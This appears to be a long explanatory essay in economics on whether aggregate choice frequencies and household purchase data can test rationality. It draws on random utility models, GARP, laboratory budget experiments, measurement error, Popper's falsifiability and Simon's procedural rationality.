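A chain of cafés may know only how often each menu was on offer and how much of each drink it sold. Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, proved that the random utility model has no testable implications for such data, except that the totals must be possible given the menus. For example, if 30% of customers could choose only between tea and coffee, at least 30% of sales must be tea or coffee. Any totals that meet every condition of this kind could come from a rational population.

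Suppose half the customers see a menu of tea and coffee, and all of them take coffee. The other half see juice as well, and all of them take tea. Adding juice has raised tea's share from 0% to 100%, the largest possible violation of regularity. But total sales are half tea and half coffee, as they would be if half the customers liked tea best and half liked coffee best. Total sales can be evidence against rationality only if the economist rules out some rankings in advance.

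Shares for each menu test the random utility model only if each option stays the same from menu to menu. Economists often lump options together. Studies of breakfast cereals, for instance, may treat everything else people eat for breakfast as one "outside option". Suppose everyone ranks pancakes first, then cereal A, then omelettes, then cereal B. In towns where shops do not stock B, the outside option is pancakes, so everyone chooses it. In towns where shops stock B, there are no pancakes and the outside option is omelettes, so everyone chooses A. Adding B seems to raise A's share from 0% to 100%, although everyone follows the same ranking.

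Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026) worked out in *Random Utility with Aggregation* what remains testable when the contents of the outside option vary in unknown ways. Shares on menus without the outside option must still fit a random utility model, and adding the outside option to a menu must not raise the share of any listed product. These are the only testable restrictions. The usual test becomes valid again if everyone ranks the options grouped into the outside option next to one another, or if the mix of those options is the same on every menu.

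The test also assumes that similar people face each menu. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) describes a delivery app in a city where half the people prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The app adds an expensive sushi restaurant, from which nobody orders, to the listings of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The ordinary sushi restaurant then gets orders from 10% of people with the short list and 90% of people with the long list. This gap arises because the app showed the long list mostly to people who already liked sushi, but it looks like a strong decoy effect. Wang proved that rational people can produce any choice shares if menus depend on tastes in this way. A failed population test is therefore evidence of irrationality only if menus are unrelated to tastes. An analyst who could follow one customer across both lists would see her order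 the same food each time.

| Data | What economists can reject | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of menus and of choices | Sales that the menus made impossible | Whether anyone is rational |
| Shares by menu, with some options lumped together | Rationality, in a few cases | Most violations that involve the lumped options |
| Shares by menu | A wholly rational population | How many people are irrational, within limits |
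| One choice per menu from each person | A fixed ranking for that person | Whether error or a change of taste caused a violation |
| Repeated choices from each menu by each person | A stable mixture of rankings for that person | Whether she followed a ranking on each occasion |

### Fifty budgets each

In the laboratory, researchers can choose budgets that cross often, which gives each person many chances to contradict herself. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, gave 168 students 50 budgets each to divide among three securities. Each security paid out in only one of three equally likely states of the world.

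Only 27 students (16%) satisfied GARP. The median student violated WARP four times, and everyone who violated GARP also violated WARP. Models that allow preference cycles but require each person to satisfy WARP, like the one Youmbi fitted to British households, therefore cannot explain these students' choices.

Most of the violations were small. On the critical cost efficiency index, which equals 1 for a consistent shopper, the median score was 0.968.

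Dembo and colleagues also asked which part of expected utility theory people violate. Under this theory, people value a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory has three main requirements. Ordering means a complete and transitive ranking of gambles. Monotonicity means never choosing a gamble when another on offer is at least as good at every level of winnings and better at some. Independence means that mixing two gambles with a third, in the same proportions, does not change which of them is better. Since Maurice Allais published his paradox in 1953, most critics of the theory have attacked independence.

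In this experiment, a student violates monotonicity if she buys less of a cheaper security than of a more expensive one. Because the states are equally likely, she could swap the two quantities and have the same chance of each payoff, with money left over. Dembo and colleagues calculated each student's efficiency score three times, adding a requirement each time.

| Requirements | Median score | Students above 0.95 | Students with a perfect score |
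|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 0.968 | 63% | 16% |
| Ordering and monotonicity | 0.898 | 28% | 0% |
| Expected utility (independence as well) | 0.874 | 16% | 0% |

For 143 of the 168 students, departures from ordering and monotonicity together lowered the score more than the further departure from independence did. For 65 students, adding independence did not lower the score at all. The comparison somewhat understates departures from independence, because the index reflects only the violations that waste the most money. If explaining a student's choices already means allowing her to waste 10% of her budget, violations of independence that waste less than 10% don't lower her score further.

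At the median, requiring monotonicity lowers the score by about seven points, while requiring an ordering lowers it by only about three. A student who overlooks a cheaper way to buy the same gamble may still follow one ranking of bundles. Exact consistency was rare in the experiment, but most of these students came close to having a ranking.

### The same households, singly and together

Most households in the supermarket records violated GARP, but Echenique, Lee and Shum found in 2011 that the households' combined purchases satisfied it. The records cover food purchases from June 1991 to June 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods and 375 goods.

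Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, used the same records to measure how quickly the violations disappear in larger groups. They tested the average purchases of randomly drawn groups of households. About 20% of single households passed GARP, compared with 70% of groups of ten and 98% of groups of 50.

Allen and Rehbeck also tested a stricter model, quasilinear utility, in which people value goods in money and their income does not affect how much they buy. No household fitted it. For each household, they calculated the smallest sum of money such that every choice came within that sum of the best available under some quasilinear utility function. The sum averaged $31.96 per four-week period, compared with average spending of $213.75, and was $5.73 for the most consistent household. Yet the average purchases of all 494 households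 fitted the model exactly. The 95% confidence interval for the average shopper's sum had an upper end of $3.17, which was still below the figure for the most consistent household.

Part of this improvement is guaranteed. Allen and Rehbeck proved that under quasilinear utility, the sum needed for average purchases can never exceed the average of the sums that individuals need. It is smaller when individuals violate the model in different directions. Suppose one person buys two units of a good at a price of 1 and six at a price of 2, and another does the reverse. The first person buys more when the price rises, but on average the two buy four units at both prices, which fits the model. GARP has no such guarantee, because the average purchases of people who each satisfy it can still violate it.

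An exact fit is much harder to get by accident. If households bought at random, ignoring prices, their average purchases would differ between periods only by chance. For any list of average baskets, only one way of matching them to the periods' prices fits quasilinear utility (leaving aside ties). With 26 periods, there are 26! equally likely matchings, so the chance of a fit is less than one in 10²⁶. Adding households does not raise this chance. Becker's result differs because his random households still had to stay within budgets that changed with prices.

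The supermarket's customers must therefore have responded to prices to some extent. But they may have been rational people whose tastes varied from month to month, or people who made mistakes that cancelled out. Allen and Rehbeck did not try to separate these explanations, and the pooled data fit both. They could, however, reject Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler's 1985 hypothesis that individual errors are systematic enough to show up in the market.

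### Errors that make rational people fail

Individual records contain errors, and tests of individuals are much more sensitive to them than tests of averages or shares. In the apples and pears example, each shopper spends 12 on each of two occasions. Suppose every shopper wants equal numbers of each fruit and so buys four apples and four pears both times. A survey records each shopper's total spending correctly but overstates one fruit and understates the other, with either fruit equally likely to be overstated. Half the records on each occasion will then show an inner bundle. If the errors are independent, a quarter of shoppers will appear to have bought inner bundles both times, and so to have violated WARP.

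An economist with only the shares would find that 50% bought an inner bundle on each occasion, which passes the population test. That verdict is right, whereas the individual records lead to the wrong one.

Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, proved that if a rational person's choices contain random errors, her chance of passing the test falls towards zero as the number of choices grows. With an error rate of 5%, for example, only 8% of people would make 50 choices without an error. More than 8% would pass, because not every error creates a contradiction, but a rule that tolerates no violations would still classify many people who have a ranking as irrational.

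Dembo estimated error rates for 47 subjects in an earlier experiment that used two securities instead of three. She assumed that each subject had a true ranking and made random mistakes in a fixed proportion of choices. For the middle half of subjects, the estimated proportion was between 5% and 14.5%. She also showed that the Houtman-Maks index, which counts the observations one must remove to restore consistency, underestimates the error rate. These figures measure how much error one must assume to keep the hypothesis that subjects have a ranking, so they cannot also be evidence for it. The later experiment with three securities gives some reason to doubt the model of occasional mistakes. Students' scores on random halves of their choices were close to their scores on all 50, which Dembo and colleagues take as a sign that occasional lapses into near-random choice were not the main problem.

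Aguiar and Kashaev (2021), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, developed a statistical test that allows for measurement errors without specifying their distribution. The test checks whether the recorded data could come from consistent purchases plus errors whose average satisfies one assumption. In a Spanish household survey, they assumed that people report their total spending correctly on average. In a laboratory experiment, they assumed that the errors average zero.

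| Data | Error allowed for | Verdict on rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish single people | Misreported purchases | Not rejected |
| Spanish couples | Misreported purchases | Rejected |
| Laboratory subjects | Slips in carrying out a choice | Strongly rejected |
| Laboratory subjects | Misperceived prices | Not rejected |

For the Spanish households, "rationality" also requires that people discount the future at a constant rate and stick to their plans. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that couples fail because the survey combines the preferences of two people. The standard test, which does not allow for error, also rejects the theory for single people and for most of the laboratory subjects.

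These results show that counting individual violations can greatly overstate irrationality. They do not show that any particular person is rational, because the test pools people and checks whether the theory could hold for all of them together. The laboratory result also depends on what counts as an error. The experimenters knew the prices exactly. If a subject misread them and chose the best bundle at the prices she thought she faced, she may have had a stable ranking even though her choices from the actual budgets contradict one another. The hypothesis that passes the pooled test is therefore weaker than the one GARP checks.

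### Repeated choices from every menu

Researchers can also apply the population test to one person by offering her the same menus many times. *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) did this with 141 people and five gambles modelled on Tversky's. Each person chose six times from each of the 26 menus containing at least two of the gambles, with other gambles mixed in. Because the experiment covered every menu, the researchers could check all the Block-Marschak sums, which was not possible in earlier studies of pairs.

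For each person, they compared the hypothesis that her choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings with one that allowed any choice probabilities. The Bayes factor measures how far the data shift the odds between the two.

| How far the data shift the odds on random utility | Participants |
|---|---|
| In favour, by a factor of more than 2.7 | 22 |
| In favour, by less than 2.7 | 93 |
| Against, by less than 2.7 | 17 |
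| Against, by a factor of 2.7 to 20 | 5 |
| Against, by a factor of more than 50 | 4 |

No single person's choices could provide strong evidence for random utility. About 6% of the choice probabilities allowed by the unrestricted explanation also fit random utility, so even choices that fit it perfectly could raise its odds by a factor of only about 17. The combined results, however, strongly favour the view that most participants, but not all, fit random utility. McCausland and colleagues put the most plausible proportion between 80% and 96%.

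This is compatible with the budget experiments, in which most people failed, because the two kinds of experiment test different things. A person who follows one ranking in the morning and another in the afternoon will violate GARP, yet her choice frequencies fit a mixture of rankings. Caliari and Petri's theorem applies to one person's frequencies as well as a population's. With five options, each correlation bound covers 25 menus, or 150 of a participant's answers. If, for every possible ranking, at least six of these answers differ from the option it ranks highest on the menu, a mixture of wholly irrational choice functions could produce the same frequencies. So a participant can pass the test with 96% of these answers following one ranking, and the result still doesn't show whether she ever had a ranking.

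*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) offers some evidence on how often this happens, from an experiment in which each subject made 75 decisions. It checks the same people in both ways. Only 27% satisfied regularity, and 66 subjects (21%) had choice frequencies that satisfied all five conditions the paper derives from random utility. Of those 66, all but one were also ordinary rational choosers, in that their choices fitted a single fixed ranking with ties allowed.

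The result is partly due to the method. The check does not allow for chance, so anyone whose answers vary between repetitions is likely to break some condition by accident. Some of the conditions are also stricter than a mixture of rankings requires. Most people who pass therefore give the same answer every time, and for them frequencies and individual choices contain almost the same information.

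At the other extreme, an experiment can have each person choose only once from a set of related menus. *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) reports choices in 32 areas, from fine art to pizza toppings. Forty people chose from each of the 26 menus in each area, and nobody saw more than one menu per area. This avoids memory and fatigue problems. If the population fails random utility, at least one member must fail it too, because averaging people who satisfy the Block-Marschak conditions gives frequencies that also satisfy them. But if the population passes, the researchers cannot check anyone for violations of property alpha, since they never see the same person choose from two related menus.

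### When tastes change

A change of taste can look exactly like irrationality. Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper who loves apples buys five apples and two pears. Later the prices have swapped and she has lost her taste for apples, so she buys two apples and five pears. Each time she spends 12 when the other bundle would have cost 9, so her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), even though she followed a ranking on each occasion.

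With a third purchase, an economist could begin to tell her apart from someone who always buys the more expensive fruit. If the first prices return, a shopper who has come to prefer pears will buy mostly pears, even though they are now the cheaper fruit, while someone who always prefers the more expensive fruit will go back to apples. This test works only if tastes do not change again.

McCausland and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in the order of each participant's answers. For each pair of gambles, they checked whether she switched exactly once, choosing one gamble for a while and then the other for all the remaining repetitions. If her probabilities stay constant and she chooses each gamble three times out of six, there are 20 equally likely orders, and only two show a single switch. Of the 141 participants, 12 had significantly more single switches than expected by chance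 at the 5% level, compared with the seven or so who would do so by luck. One participant switched exactly once in each of the ten pairs. The probability of a result that extreme by chance was less than one in ten million, so her behaviour almost certainly changed during the session.

Her frequencies could still pass the random utility test, since they may be a mixture of her earlier and later rankings. A population whose members' tastes fluctuate could also pass, as long as the distribution of tastes stays the same from menu to menu. In Allen and Rehbeck's stricter model, that condition also makes fluctuating tastes cancel out in average purchases. This is one reason they could not tell the households' changes of taste from mistakes.

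Panel data follow the same people over time, so economists can gradually relax the assumption that tastes are fixed. For example, they can let each person's preference ranking change once and test her purchases before and after that date separately. This weakens the test, because fifty purchases form 1,225 pairs that could each reveal a contradiction, while two sets of 25 form only 600 in total. The test is weaker still if economists choose the date after seeing the data, since a person then passes if any date removes the contradictions. If her ranking may change before every purchase, there are no pairs left to compare, and no set of purchases could show that she chose irrationally.

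### What linked choices recover

In the half-and-half restaurant, two linked orders from each diner would distinguish the rational diners from the switchers. In 2023, Dardanoni, Manzini and co-authors studied such data, called "mixture choice data", which record the joint distribution of the same people's choices across several menus. According to Wang, they showed that these data can reveal both people's preferences and how they think, including limits on how many options they consider.

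For example, take the rational population of tea, coffee and juice drinkers, of whom 20% rank juice first. Suppose that a quarter of the people in every group read only the first two items on a menu, and that juice comes last. They choose normally from pairs but never notice juice on the full menu. Its share there falls from 20% to 15%, while tea's rises from 50% to 52.5% and coffee's from 30% to 32.5%.

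These shares still pass the population test. An economist with only the shares would conclude that everyone was rational and that 15% liked juice best. With records linking each person's choices, she would see that 20% choose juice over both tea and coffee when offered pairs, and that a quarter of them choose something else from the full menu. If inattention is equally common among people with other tastes, she can infer that a quarter of the whole population reads only two items.

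The last step needs that assumption because a tea lover who never notices juice chooses as she would if she had read the whole menu. We also can't tell from the records why the juice lovers switched. Some might have seen juice on the full menu and decided against it, perhaps because a longer menu made them doubt that it was fresh. The linked choices show that a twentieth of the population violates property alpha, but we would need a theory of how people read menus to attribute the violations to inattention.

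## Is the hypothesis unfalsifiable, and is such behaviour rational?

Linked records, unlike choice frequencies, can show that a particular person has no fixed ranking. Caliari and Petri write that their results call into question whether the rational interpretation of choice frequencies is falsifiable. Whether they are right depends on which of two hypotheses we mean.

### Two hypotheses

Hypothesis A is about choice frequencies and holds if some fixed mixture of rational people would produce the observed shares on every menu. Hypothesis B is about individuals, and it requires each member of the population to follow their own fixed ranking on every menu.

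If B is true, and people who face different menus have the same mix of tastes, then A is also true, because the population is a mixture of the required kind. Evidence against A is therefore evidence against B. The philosopher Karl Popper called a hypothesis falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and B meets this standard even when economists see only how often each option is chosen. If tea's share rises from 45% to 50% when juice joins the menu, at least 5% of people have no ranking. Individual records can contradict B more directly, since B is false if even one person takes tea from the full menu but coffee when offered only tea and coffee.

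Taken literally, B is almost certainly false of any large population, since experiments that follow individuals keep finding some who make inconsistent choices. Economists usually care about a weaker claim, for example that at least 90% of people are rational. Choice frequencies can refute this claim too. If adding an option to a menu raises another option's share by 15 percentage points, at least 15% of people violate property alpha.

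A pass is much less informative than a failure. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. Take the shoppers with two budgets, and suppose an economist knows the shares exactly. A wholly rational population and Becker's impulsive population, in which one shopper in nine is a violator, are both certain to pass, so a pass leaves the odds between them unchanged.

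A pass rules out populations in which violators outnumber bargain hunters. Suppose the economist compares B with the rival hypothesis that every mix of the four kinds of shopper is equally likely. Violators outnumber bargain hunters in half of these mixes, so a pass doubles the odds on B. But under the rival hypothesis, a pass lowers the expected share of violators only from 25% to 12.5%.

### What the theorems establish

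The non-falsifiability that Caliari and Petri describe concerns data that already satisfy A. If A holds, the further claim that everyone behind the frequencies is rational makes no new prediction about those frequencies, because A already allows exactly the frequencies that a rational population could produce. This follows from the definitions alone. The theorems also show exactly which frequencies could come from a population with no rational members and, in every other case, how large the irrational share could be.

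Two incompatible hypotheses fit the same data equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. Hypothesis B would be unfalsifiable only if no possible observation counted against it. Caliari and Petri's results show that aggregate data cannot settle which hypothesis is true. Data on individual choices can, and although Caliari and Petri do not assume that the analyst sees individual choice functions, they note that in experiments she often does.

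The same theorems show that any frequencies that violate a correlation bound falsify the opposite hypothesis, that nobody is rational. The population test and the correlation bounds check different things, so a population can satisfy both, only one, or neither.

| Choice frequencies | Population test | Correlation bounds | Possible share of rational people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee and juice, as in the original table | Pass | Satisfied | 0% to 100% |
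| The same, but with tea at 45% against coffee | Fail | Satisfied | 0% to 95% |
| Chicken and steak, split 51/49 | Pass | Violated | 2% to 100% |
| Chicken at 99% on the full menu and 98% against steak | Fail | Violated | 97% to 99% |

In the bottom row, as in the other restaurant examples, nobody orders frogs' legs when anything else is available. Adding frogs' legs to the menu raises chicken's share from 98% to 99%, so at least 1% of diners are irrational. But chicken's three shares add up to 297%, 97 points above the limit of 200%, so at least 97% are rational.

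Caliari and Petri point out that, paradoxically, frequencies that fail the test may require more people to be rational than frequencies that pass. They therefore warn that a test based only on how far the frequencies are from fitting a rational population can miss relevant information about individuals.

The same difficulty can arise with other models. Caliari and Petri credit the economist Ran Spiegler with the general question, behind their result, of when people who violate a model can produce the same aggregate data as people who follow it. They suggest asking this about models of limited attention. Choice frequencies that fit shoppers who overlook some products might also come from shoppers who overlook none, and an economist who assumed from the start that shoppers overlook some products would never notice.

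### When another assumption is at fault

B implies A only under other assumptions, so a failed test may mean that one of those is false instead of B. One assumption is that the groups of people who face different menus have the same mix of tastes. This was false for the delivery app that showed its longer list mostly to sushi lovers. Another is that the options stay the same from menu to menu. Liao and colleagues point out that this may fail when a category such as "beef" covers different products.

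Whether a test rejects rational choice can also depend on assumptions about randomness. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) states that when choices vary, either between people or from one occasion to the next, expected utility theory cannot be tested without restrictions on that variation or a model of it.

For example, suppose people choose between 30 for certain and an 80% chance of 40, and then between a 25% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of 40. The chances of winning in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers the 30 option in one choice should prefer it in the other. Now suppose that 80% of people choose the 30 option in the first choice and 59% in the second.

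If tastes vary but each person follows the theory exactly, the two shares should be equal, and the data refute the theory. People may instead share the same tastes but misjudge the value of each gamble by a random amount. Cutting the chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in value to a quarter, so errors of the same size reverse more choices. If the errors take the form that produces a logit model, a share of 80% in the first case implies about 59% in the second, and the same data fit the theory perfectly.

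A defender of B can blame any failed test on one of these other assumptions. This makes B unfalsifiable only if researchers cannot check that assumption separately, and they often can. For example, an experimenter who assigns menus by lottery knows that menus do not depend on tastes, apart from chance differences between the groups. If the choice frequencies still violate regularity by a wide margin, the defender can no longer blame a link between menus and tastes. That explanation often remains possible in household surveys, because prices and budgets were not assigned by lottery.

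The assumption that tastes stay fixed is harder to check. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report Philip Mirowski and Stanley Wong's objection that people do not buy the same basket twice at the same moment, and their tastes may change between purchases. They also cite Bruce Caldwell, who examined five experiments on rationality and found the results so open to interpretation that he considered the hypothesis untestable so far. His conclusion is too strong for B, which assumes that rankings stay fixed. It holds only for a version in which a person's ranking may change before every choice.

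### The outcome of a "rational" procedure?

Even if economists could identify the people behind the data, they might disagree about whether to call the data rational. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001) raised this question in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, the working paper behind their study of British households. Tests would be unlikely to reject rationality for the average purchases of Becker's impulsive households, whether or not the tests assumed a particular formula for demand. But Blundell and colleagues thought it unclear whether one would want to describe such data as "the outcome of a 'rational' procedure".

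Becker would say that demand theory doesn't require an answer. In the conclusion of his 1962 article, he observed that economists had mostly wanted to know how large markets respond to changes, but had developed their theory for a single household or firm and scaled up the response of a typical unit to get the market's. He wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", a line that Sundstrom (2014) quotes.

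Milton Friedman (1953) had already supplied a philosophical defence of this attitude in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, where he argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. His best-known example, quoted by Evonomics, is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he had worked out the angles with mathematical formulas. Nobody believes he does the calculations, but we trust the formulas to predict his shots because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could achieve much the same results.

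This is a strong defence of demand theory as a tool for forecasting. A government that wants to know how a tax on sugar will affect total sales doesn't need to know how individual shoppers decide what to buy. The forecast is also more secure if it holds for impulsive shoppers as well as careful ones, because it doesn't then depend on a disputed theory of psychology. Caliari and Petri end by noting that the usual case for efficient financial markets also relies on investors' errors being uncorrelated.

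But the billiard player differs from Becker's households in an important way. He makes good shots himself, whereas an impulsive household usually does not buy a good bundle. Suppose that every household really has the tastes of the Cobb-Douglas consumer with equal weights on two goods, and would do best to spend half its budget on each. If households choose at random, the average bundle is exactly the best one. The average household, however, does considerably worse. With income and prices fixed, its utility depends on its budget shares *s* and 1 − *s* through

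½ ln *s* + ½ ln(1 − *s*).

At the best choice, *s* = ½, this is about −0.69, while random choices average −1. The difference of 0.31 is what a careful household would lose if its income fell by 26%. Yet the population's total purchases are the same as if everyone had chosen well.

In a passage quoted by Cameron Murray, Becker says that households behave both as if they were rational and as if they were irrational, because he attributes downward-sloping demand to a general principle "which includes a wide class of irrational behavior as well". Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use Friedman's own criterion to argue against assuming rationality. If rational and irrational households would produce the same demand curves, they argue, economists should prefer the less restrictive assumption, which allows both. Sundstrom adds that a market with such demand curves need not be efficient. Regular aggregate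 behaviour is enough for this part of demand theory, but it gives no reason to call the way households choose rational.

### Judging how people decide

Herbert Simon thought that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rationality". In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If someone wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, there is one substantively rational answer (ties aside), whoever the person is. Whether her choice is procedurally rational depends on how she looked for that answer.

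Simon wrote that psychologists tend to call behaviour irrational when it is an impulsive response without enough thought, which is very close to how Becker described his impulsive households. By this standard, the behaviour Blundell and colleagues ask about is clearly not rational, since averaging the households' purchases does not change how any of them decided.

Procedural rationality and a fixed ranking can each occur without the other. Someone who always orders whichever dish comes first in the alphabet satisfies property alpha, since alphabetical order is a ranking, but she has not thought about what she wants to eat. The diner who switches from salmon to steak on hearing about the frogs' legs violates property alpha because he has used the menu to judge the chef.

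Simon's examples show why good deliberation need not lead to the best answer. Comparing every route through a set of cities would find the shortest, but as cities are added, the number of routes soon exceeds what any computer can handle. A sensible traveller uses a method that finds a good route in reasonable time. Expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 continuations before a move, and stop when they find one that is good enough. People who decide like this may choose inconsistently across menus, because the order in which they consider options can affect where they stop.

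In another of Simon's examples, people see a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and have to predict the next one. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time. Most people guess X only about 70% of the time, and so are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They seem to be looking for a pattern, which is often sensible but fails here. An economist who saw only the shares of guesses could explain them equally well by supposing that 70% of people preferred X.

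Economists often can't apply the procedural answer, because spending surveys record what households bought, not how they decided. If rationality depends on how people decide, neither a pass nor a failure on the British data can show whether the households were rational, and someone would have to study how they shop. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that several distinguished economists, including Friedman, had placed the study of decision-making outside economics.

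Amartya Sen also questioned the link between choice and preference. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer retell a story from his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, in which a boy asks a girl to choose between a big apple and a small one. She takes the big one, and he is upset. She asks which he would have chosen, and when he says the small one, she replies that he has got what he wanted. But he would have taken the small apple out of commitment to the principle that one should leave the larger portion to others, not because he liked it better.

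A child who always takes the second-largest apple also violates property alpha. Offered a small apple and a big one, he takes the small one, but when somebody adds a huge apple, he takes the big one. A population of such children would fail the population test as badly as possible, because adding the huge apple would raise the big one's share from 0% to 100%. Their choices are polite and easy to explain, but no fixed ranking of apples fits them. Sen's example therefore counts against treating consistency as the whole of rationality and against reading a person's welfare directly from their choices.

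### Is random utility a standard for one person?

A population of people with different fixed rankings fits a random utility model, and each person in it is rational. It doesn't follow that the population is rational, or that it makes sense to ask whether it is. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, by Efe Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid, cites the economist James Buchanan, who argued in 1954 that society is not an organic entity and that it is meaningless to ask whether it is rational. Even if nobody makes a mistake, pooled choices can form a majority cycle, as in Si's example of three people with different rankings.

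When the frequencies come from one person, it makes sense to ask whether the behaviour is rational, and Ok and Tserenjigmid deny that fitting a random utility model is enough to make it so. They describe a politician who tosses a coin before expressing any opinion, then speaks as a committed Republican or a committed socialist depending on the result. This behaviour fits a random utility model with two rankings, but most people would call it inconsistent. The politician differs from someone who takes Republican positions on half the issues and socialist positions on the other half, and keeps to them.

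Ok and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter standard. For each menu, they keep every option that the person chooses at least a certain fraction as often as her most frequent choice. They check whether the kept options are the best ones according to some preference, which may include ties and pairs that she cannot compare. They repeat this for every fraction up to 1. One person counts as at least as rational as another if her choices pass at every fraction where the other person's do.

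Suppose someone ranks tea, coffee and juice in that order half the time and in the reverse order the other half. From any pair, she chooses each drink half the time, so both are kept. From the full menu, she chooses tea half the time, juice half the time and coffee never. Coffee is therefore kept when paired with either of the other drinks but dropped when all three are available, and no preference of the permitted kind explains this. Her choices fail at every fraction and so get the lowest possible rating, even though they fit a random utility model exactly.

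If she follows the first ranking 60% of the time, she makes the less common choice from each menu two-thirds as often as the more common one. Her choices then fail at fractions up to two-thirds. Above that, only the first ranking's choices remain, so they pass. In general, someone who alternates between two rankings in fixed proportions gets the highest rating as long as the rankings do not put any three options in opposite orders.

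Ok and Tserenjigmid examined the 26 participants in Tversky's experiment on gambles and its later counterpart by Regenwetter and colleagues. Four participants made choices that violated the weakest version of transitivity for frequencies but were consistent with random utility.

The new standard still uses only choice frequencies. Suppose one diner's choices over many evenings match those of the half-and-half restaurant. She gets the highest rating, because chicken and steak look tied and both beat frogs' legs. She would get the same rating whether she followed one of two rankings each evening or one of the two switching patterns, and in the second case she never had a ranking.

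The treatment of ties is also controversial. Someone who chooses each option on every menu equally often gets the highest rating, because she may be indifferent. The swaps index, which doesn't allow ties, can give her the worst rating. Ok and Tserenjigmid defend their more generous approach with an example from Tversky. A traveller can't decide between Paris and Rome, so she tosses a coin. She would still toss a coin if Paris were a dollar cheaper, although she would always choose the discounted trip to Paris over the full-price one. If she makes all three choices once, there is a one-in-four chance that she chooses full-price Paris over Rome, Rome over discounted Paris, and discounted Paris over full-price Paris. It seems harsh to call her irrational because of this cycle.

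Indifference can't make random choice rational for Becker's impulsive households in the same way if they prefer more to less. The two budget lines for apples and pears cross at four of each. Someone who was indifferent between all bundles on each line would have to like every bundle on both lines equally, because both lines include the crossing bundle. But six apples and three pears, on the second line, is more of both fruits than five apples and two pears, on the first. So whether random choice is rational depends on the options as well as the person, and it isn't rational for these households when the budget lines cross.

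### Who gains from a change in prices

These disagreements matter when economists use choices to judge whether people are better off. Caliari and Petri discuss the case in which half the population buys an inner bundle on each of two budgets. One reading is that everyone is rational, and half are apple lovers and half are pear lovers, with strong and opposed tastes. The other is that half are bargain hunters, with moderate tastes, and half are violators.

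The table shows a typical pair of purchases for each kind of shopper. Shoppers have 12 to spend each time, and prices are the same as before (2 for apples and 1 for pears, then the reverse).

| Kind of shopper | First purchase | Second purchase | Effect of the price change on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple lover | 5 apples, 2 pears | 6 apples, 3 pears | Better off |
| Pear lover | 3 apples, 6 pears | 2 apples, 5 pears | Worse off |
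| Bargain hunter | 3 apples, 6 pears | 6 apples, 3 pears | Unclear |
| Violator | 5 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples, 5 pears | Contradictory |

At the new prices, the apple lover could buy her first bundle for 9 and have 3 left over, so the change makes her better off. The pear lover could have bought her second bundle for 9 at the old prices but preferred what she bought then, so she is worse off. Each of the bargain hunter's bundles would have cost 15 at the other prices, which she could not afford, so her purchases do not reveal which prices suit her better. The violator's purchases support arguments both that she gained and that she lost.

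On the first reading, the price change helps half the population and harms the other half, while on the second, the purchases do not clearly show that it helps or harms anyone. An economist who relied on averages would conclude that the change leaves a representative shopper no better or worse off, because the average purchase is four apples and four pears on both occasions and costs 12 both times. The as-if defence therefore works for the totals but not for judging welfare, since the average does not show who gains and who loses.

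Evidence about how people decide could help economists interpret the violators' choices. If the violators buy the more expensive fruit because they take a high price as a sign of quality, an economist could find out whether that fruit is better. If it isn't, they would have done better with the cheaper fruit on both occasions, and accurate information might help them more than a change in prices. The economist couldn't learn this from the purchases alone. If the same shares described one person's repeated purchases, Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure couldn't separate the two readings either, because it depends only on the frequencies. Caliari and Petri conclude that welfare judgments always depend on how the analyst interprets the data, including what she already knows about how rational people are.

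### Which predictions survive

Both interpretations give the same sales forecasts at the observed prices, because both reproduce the observed shares. If the first prices return and behaviour stays the same, both predict that half the shoppers will buy five apples and two pears and the other half will buy three apples and six pears.

She can't predict what particular customers will do. Suppose she lists everyone who bought five apples on the first occasion. After the prices swap, each of them will buy six apples under the first reading, but two under the second.

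The restaurant example raises the same problem. If the kitchen stops serving frogs' legs, rational diners keep ordering the same dish as before and lose nothing. If the diners are switchers, they all change their main course, but the totals for chicken and steak stay the same. It is unclear whether the switchers enjoy their meals more or less, because their preference between chicken and steak depends on what else is on the menu.

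Some predictions about new menus also depend on which reading we adopt. Suppose apples and pears both cost 1.5, so that shoppers with 12 to spend can buy eight pieces of fruit. An apple lover could still afford her earlier bundle of five apples and two pears, which she preferred to everything else she could have bought at the first prices. At those prices she could have bought any bundle of eight pieces with fewer than four apples, so she will now buy at least four apples. By the same reasoning, a pear lover will buy at least four pears. Under the first reading, therefore, no more than half the population will buy more than four apples, and no more than half will buy more than four pears.

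No such prediction follows from the second reading. The bargain hunters can't afford their earlier bundles, which would each cost 13.5, so their past purchases don't restrict what they buy now. Violators have no ranking from which to predict their choices. The share of people who buy more than four apples could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

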